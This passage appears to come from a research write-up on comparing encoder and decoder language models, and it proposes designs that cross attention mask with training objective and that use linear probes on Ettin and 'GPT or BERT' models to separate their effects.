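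Every cell has some results, but none are linear-probe scores. They come from different models and tests, so we can't subtract one cell from another. The closest earlier work, Voita and colleagues' comparison of three small transformers, covered neither of the opposite combinations.

A complete comparison would need all four combinations of attention mask and training objective, because the effect of the mask may depend on the objective. Suppose that, in models trained to predict masked words, a probe scored 90% with a bidirectional mask and 80% with a causal mask, and that in models trained to predict the next word, it scored 86% with a bidirectional mask and 85% with a causal mask. The usual encoder (bidirectional, masked words) would lead the usual decoder (causal, next word) by 5 points. But the bidirectional mask would add 10 points with masked-word training and only 1 point with next-word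 training, so no single number would describe how much of the lead is due to the mask.

Another option is to use one model with both masks. *GPT or BERT* (2024) presents a network that learns both objectives with the same weights. It predicts each masked word from the position before it, as LLM2Vec does. A researcher could run the same sentences through such a network once with each mask and probe both sets of hidden states. Size, data and weights would be identical, so any difference would come from the mask.

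### From fine-tuned scores to hidden states

As with the converted Gemma models, a score after fine-tuning partly reflects how well a model adapts. Ettin's encoders could therefore outscore its decoders on MNLI even if linear probes on the frozen models were equally accurate for both.

Ettin is well suited to testing this directly. Weller and colleagues publicly released the models, their training data and checkpoints saved every 8.5 billion tokens. The two models in each pair have the same width, depth and vocabulary, so a researcher can compare them layer by layer without worrying about Cover's threshold or differences in how words are split into tokens. The converted models add two more versions at each size.

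The choice of concepts could help show whether the attention mask or the training objective causes a gap between encoder and decoder. If the mask causes it, a probe on the decoder should fail to identify the sense of "bank" only when the clue comes after the word. If the objective causes it, the gap should shrink when the probe uses earlier layers. For topic or sentiment, researchers should probe both the average of all token representations and the representation of the last token.
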